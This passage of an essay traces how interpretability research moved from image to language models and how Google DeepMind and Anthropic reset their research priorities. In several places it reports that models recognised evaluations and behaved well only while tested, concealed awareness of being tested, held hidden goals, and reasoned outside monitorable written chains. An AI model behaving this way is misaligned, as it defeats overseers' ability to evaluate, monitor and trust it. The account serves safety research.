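The design of language models could change again. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) expects recent findings about neurons in transformers to carry over to other models at least in part, but perhaps only until developers adopt a fully recurrent design, which passes information from each step to the next. It is also unclear whether the findings apply to companies' own models, whose designs are secret. Nanda's worry about wasted effort now applies to most of the field, because so much of it studies one architecture.

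### Chatbots, funding and access to models

ChatGPT came too late to have started the change. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, almost a year after Anthropic's first paper on transformer circuits and only a few weeks before Nanda observed that most of the field was already working on language models. GPT-3 is a better candidate for the original cause, though ChatGPT may have brought in many of the people who joined later.

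Funding probably affected newcomers more than it affected people already studying vision. Students needed supervisors and funders needed people to support, as Saphra and Wiegreffe put it, and mechanistic interpretability offered both. They quote Sasha Rush, a Cornell professor, who found that it excited people about to start a PhD more than any other topic. A young researcher with no earlier work to give up lost little by choosing language models. But the funders may have been responding to arguments about AI risk like Nanda's, so money is hard to treat as a separate cause.

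Companies had commercial reasons to pay for this research. Amodei notes that the law requires an explanation for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, which can prevent a lender from using a model that nobody understands. This gives companies a reason to study the models they sell, which in Anthropic's case are language models.

Access to models had mattered to Olah, but it doesn't explain why so few outsiders studied vision, because InceptionV1 and two versions of CLIP were free to download. Outsiders could also study language using public models such as GPT-2.

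This suggests that the people who led the move were guided first by their judgments about which models would matter. Grants, jobs and better software then made language models the easier choice for those who followed. Vision research had less of all three, so newcomers needed a particular reason to choose it.

### Google DeepMind gives up on complete explanations

Interpretability teams have since changed direction again, this time within research on language models, and have explained their reasons in more detail than the vision researchers did. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the method that had also revived work on InceptionV1, but announced in March 2025 that it was giving them lower priority.

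Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, mistakenly described this decision about one method as a step back from mechanistic interpretability as a whole, and contrasted it with Amodei's essay of the following month, which called for more such research. The update's title, listed among the team's publications in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, refers only to sparse autoencoders.

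A broader change followed on 1 December 2025, when Nanda, Smith and six colleagues published Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They announced that the team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on concrete tasks.

Google DeepMind's team had good evidence for its decision about sparse autoencoders. It had expected a classifier built on their features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly wrong. The features also worked poorly for removing unwanted knowledge from a model, but they were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. The team therefore judged that the method had some use, but not enough to justify the work the field was putting into it.

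An experiment by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic also influenced Nanda, who discussed it at the start of his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Lindsey's team used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They didn't need a circuit for this, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple direction.

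The wider change depended more on the team's priorities. Its members wanted results within about ten years and took seriously the chance that human-level AI could arrive in two to five. They listed obstacles to complete explanations, including superposition and autoencoder errors that showed no sign of going away, but admitted that more ambitious work might succeed with enough time, so someone with no deadline could accept their evidence and continue. According to Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

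DeepMind's researchers tested sparse autoencoders on language models and reported where the method failed before moving on. The Circuits group published no comparable failure before it left vision, and its last major study, on CLIP, was a success. DeepMind's team now gives exploratory work about two weeks before looking for a concrete task to check it against. The curve detector project took months, so under that rule the curve detectors might never have received so much attention.

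### Anthropic's priorities in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year after DeepMind's. Its main aim had been to break networks into understandable components and explain how these work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December, said that over the past year the team had turned towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

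Lindsey mainly cited changes in the models. Developers often check a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Claude and other systems had also misbehaved in real use, and Anthropic needed to find out why. These are reasons to want answers sooner, whether or not a complete explanation is possible.

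Evidence about methods mattered too. A complete account of a network's mechanisms had proved difficult, Lindsey acknowledged, while translating its activity into text was working better. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the translation involves two copies of a language model. One copy, V, turns an activation x into a written description t. The other, R, has to reconstruct the activation from the description alone:

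t = V(x)
x̂ = R(t)

Training rewards both copies when x̂ is close to x. A sparse autoencoder works on the same principle, but uses a list of active features instead of a passage of text. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

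At Anthropic, then, priorities seem to have mattered more than disappointing results, while at DeepMind the two were more evenly balanced. The two decisions aren't independent evidence that complete explanations are out of reach, since the researchers follow one another's work closely and DeepMind's main example came from Lindsey's team. Both changes also make these companies less likely to return to image classifiers, because models like InceptionV1 don't produce written reasoning or detect when they are being tested.

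### Cammarata's return to InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata, one of the original Circuits authors, did return to vision. By November 2026 Cammarata was at Goodfire and had spent many months studying neurons in both image and language models. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers, its author included, had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated things into the same neurons.

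That evidence included *Zoom In*'s example of superposition, a car feature that InceptionV1 seemed to spread across dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now reports that no later neuron recovers the car feature from those neurons. It was the only example the group had shown, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's unreadable late layers to faults in its design, and says weak tools made the problem look worse. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100% when the network was given design improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. Its size and training data stayed the same. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones represented broader categories, such as many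 kinds of car, rather than arbitrary mixtures.

According to Cammarata, a neuron that still looks like a mixture has often grown in stages. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. A little-noticed part of the 2021 article on CLIP's neurons had already suggested this, but at the time Cammarata hadn't watched neurons develop during training.

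If Cammarata is right, the Circuits group might have got past its main obstacle by studying a better-designed image model, without waiting for sparse autoencoders. But the essay is informal, and Cammarata calls its thesis a working hypothesis. The thesis fits poorly with the human tests by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, who found that newer image models were no easier to understand than InceptionV1. But they tested existing networks rather than an improved version of one, and relied on examples of a neuron's strongest and weakest responses, so both results could be correct. People who had no part in building Cammarata's network would need to test it in the same way.

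Other researchers have found related results in language models. Cammarata describes a preliminary audit in which roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, had one main job, although the figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation the researcher includes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

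Investors and executives are also interested. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.
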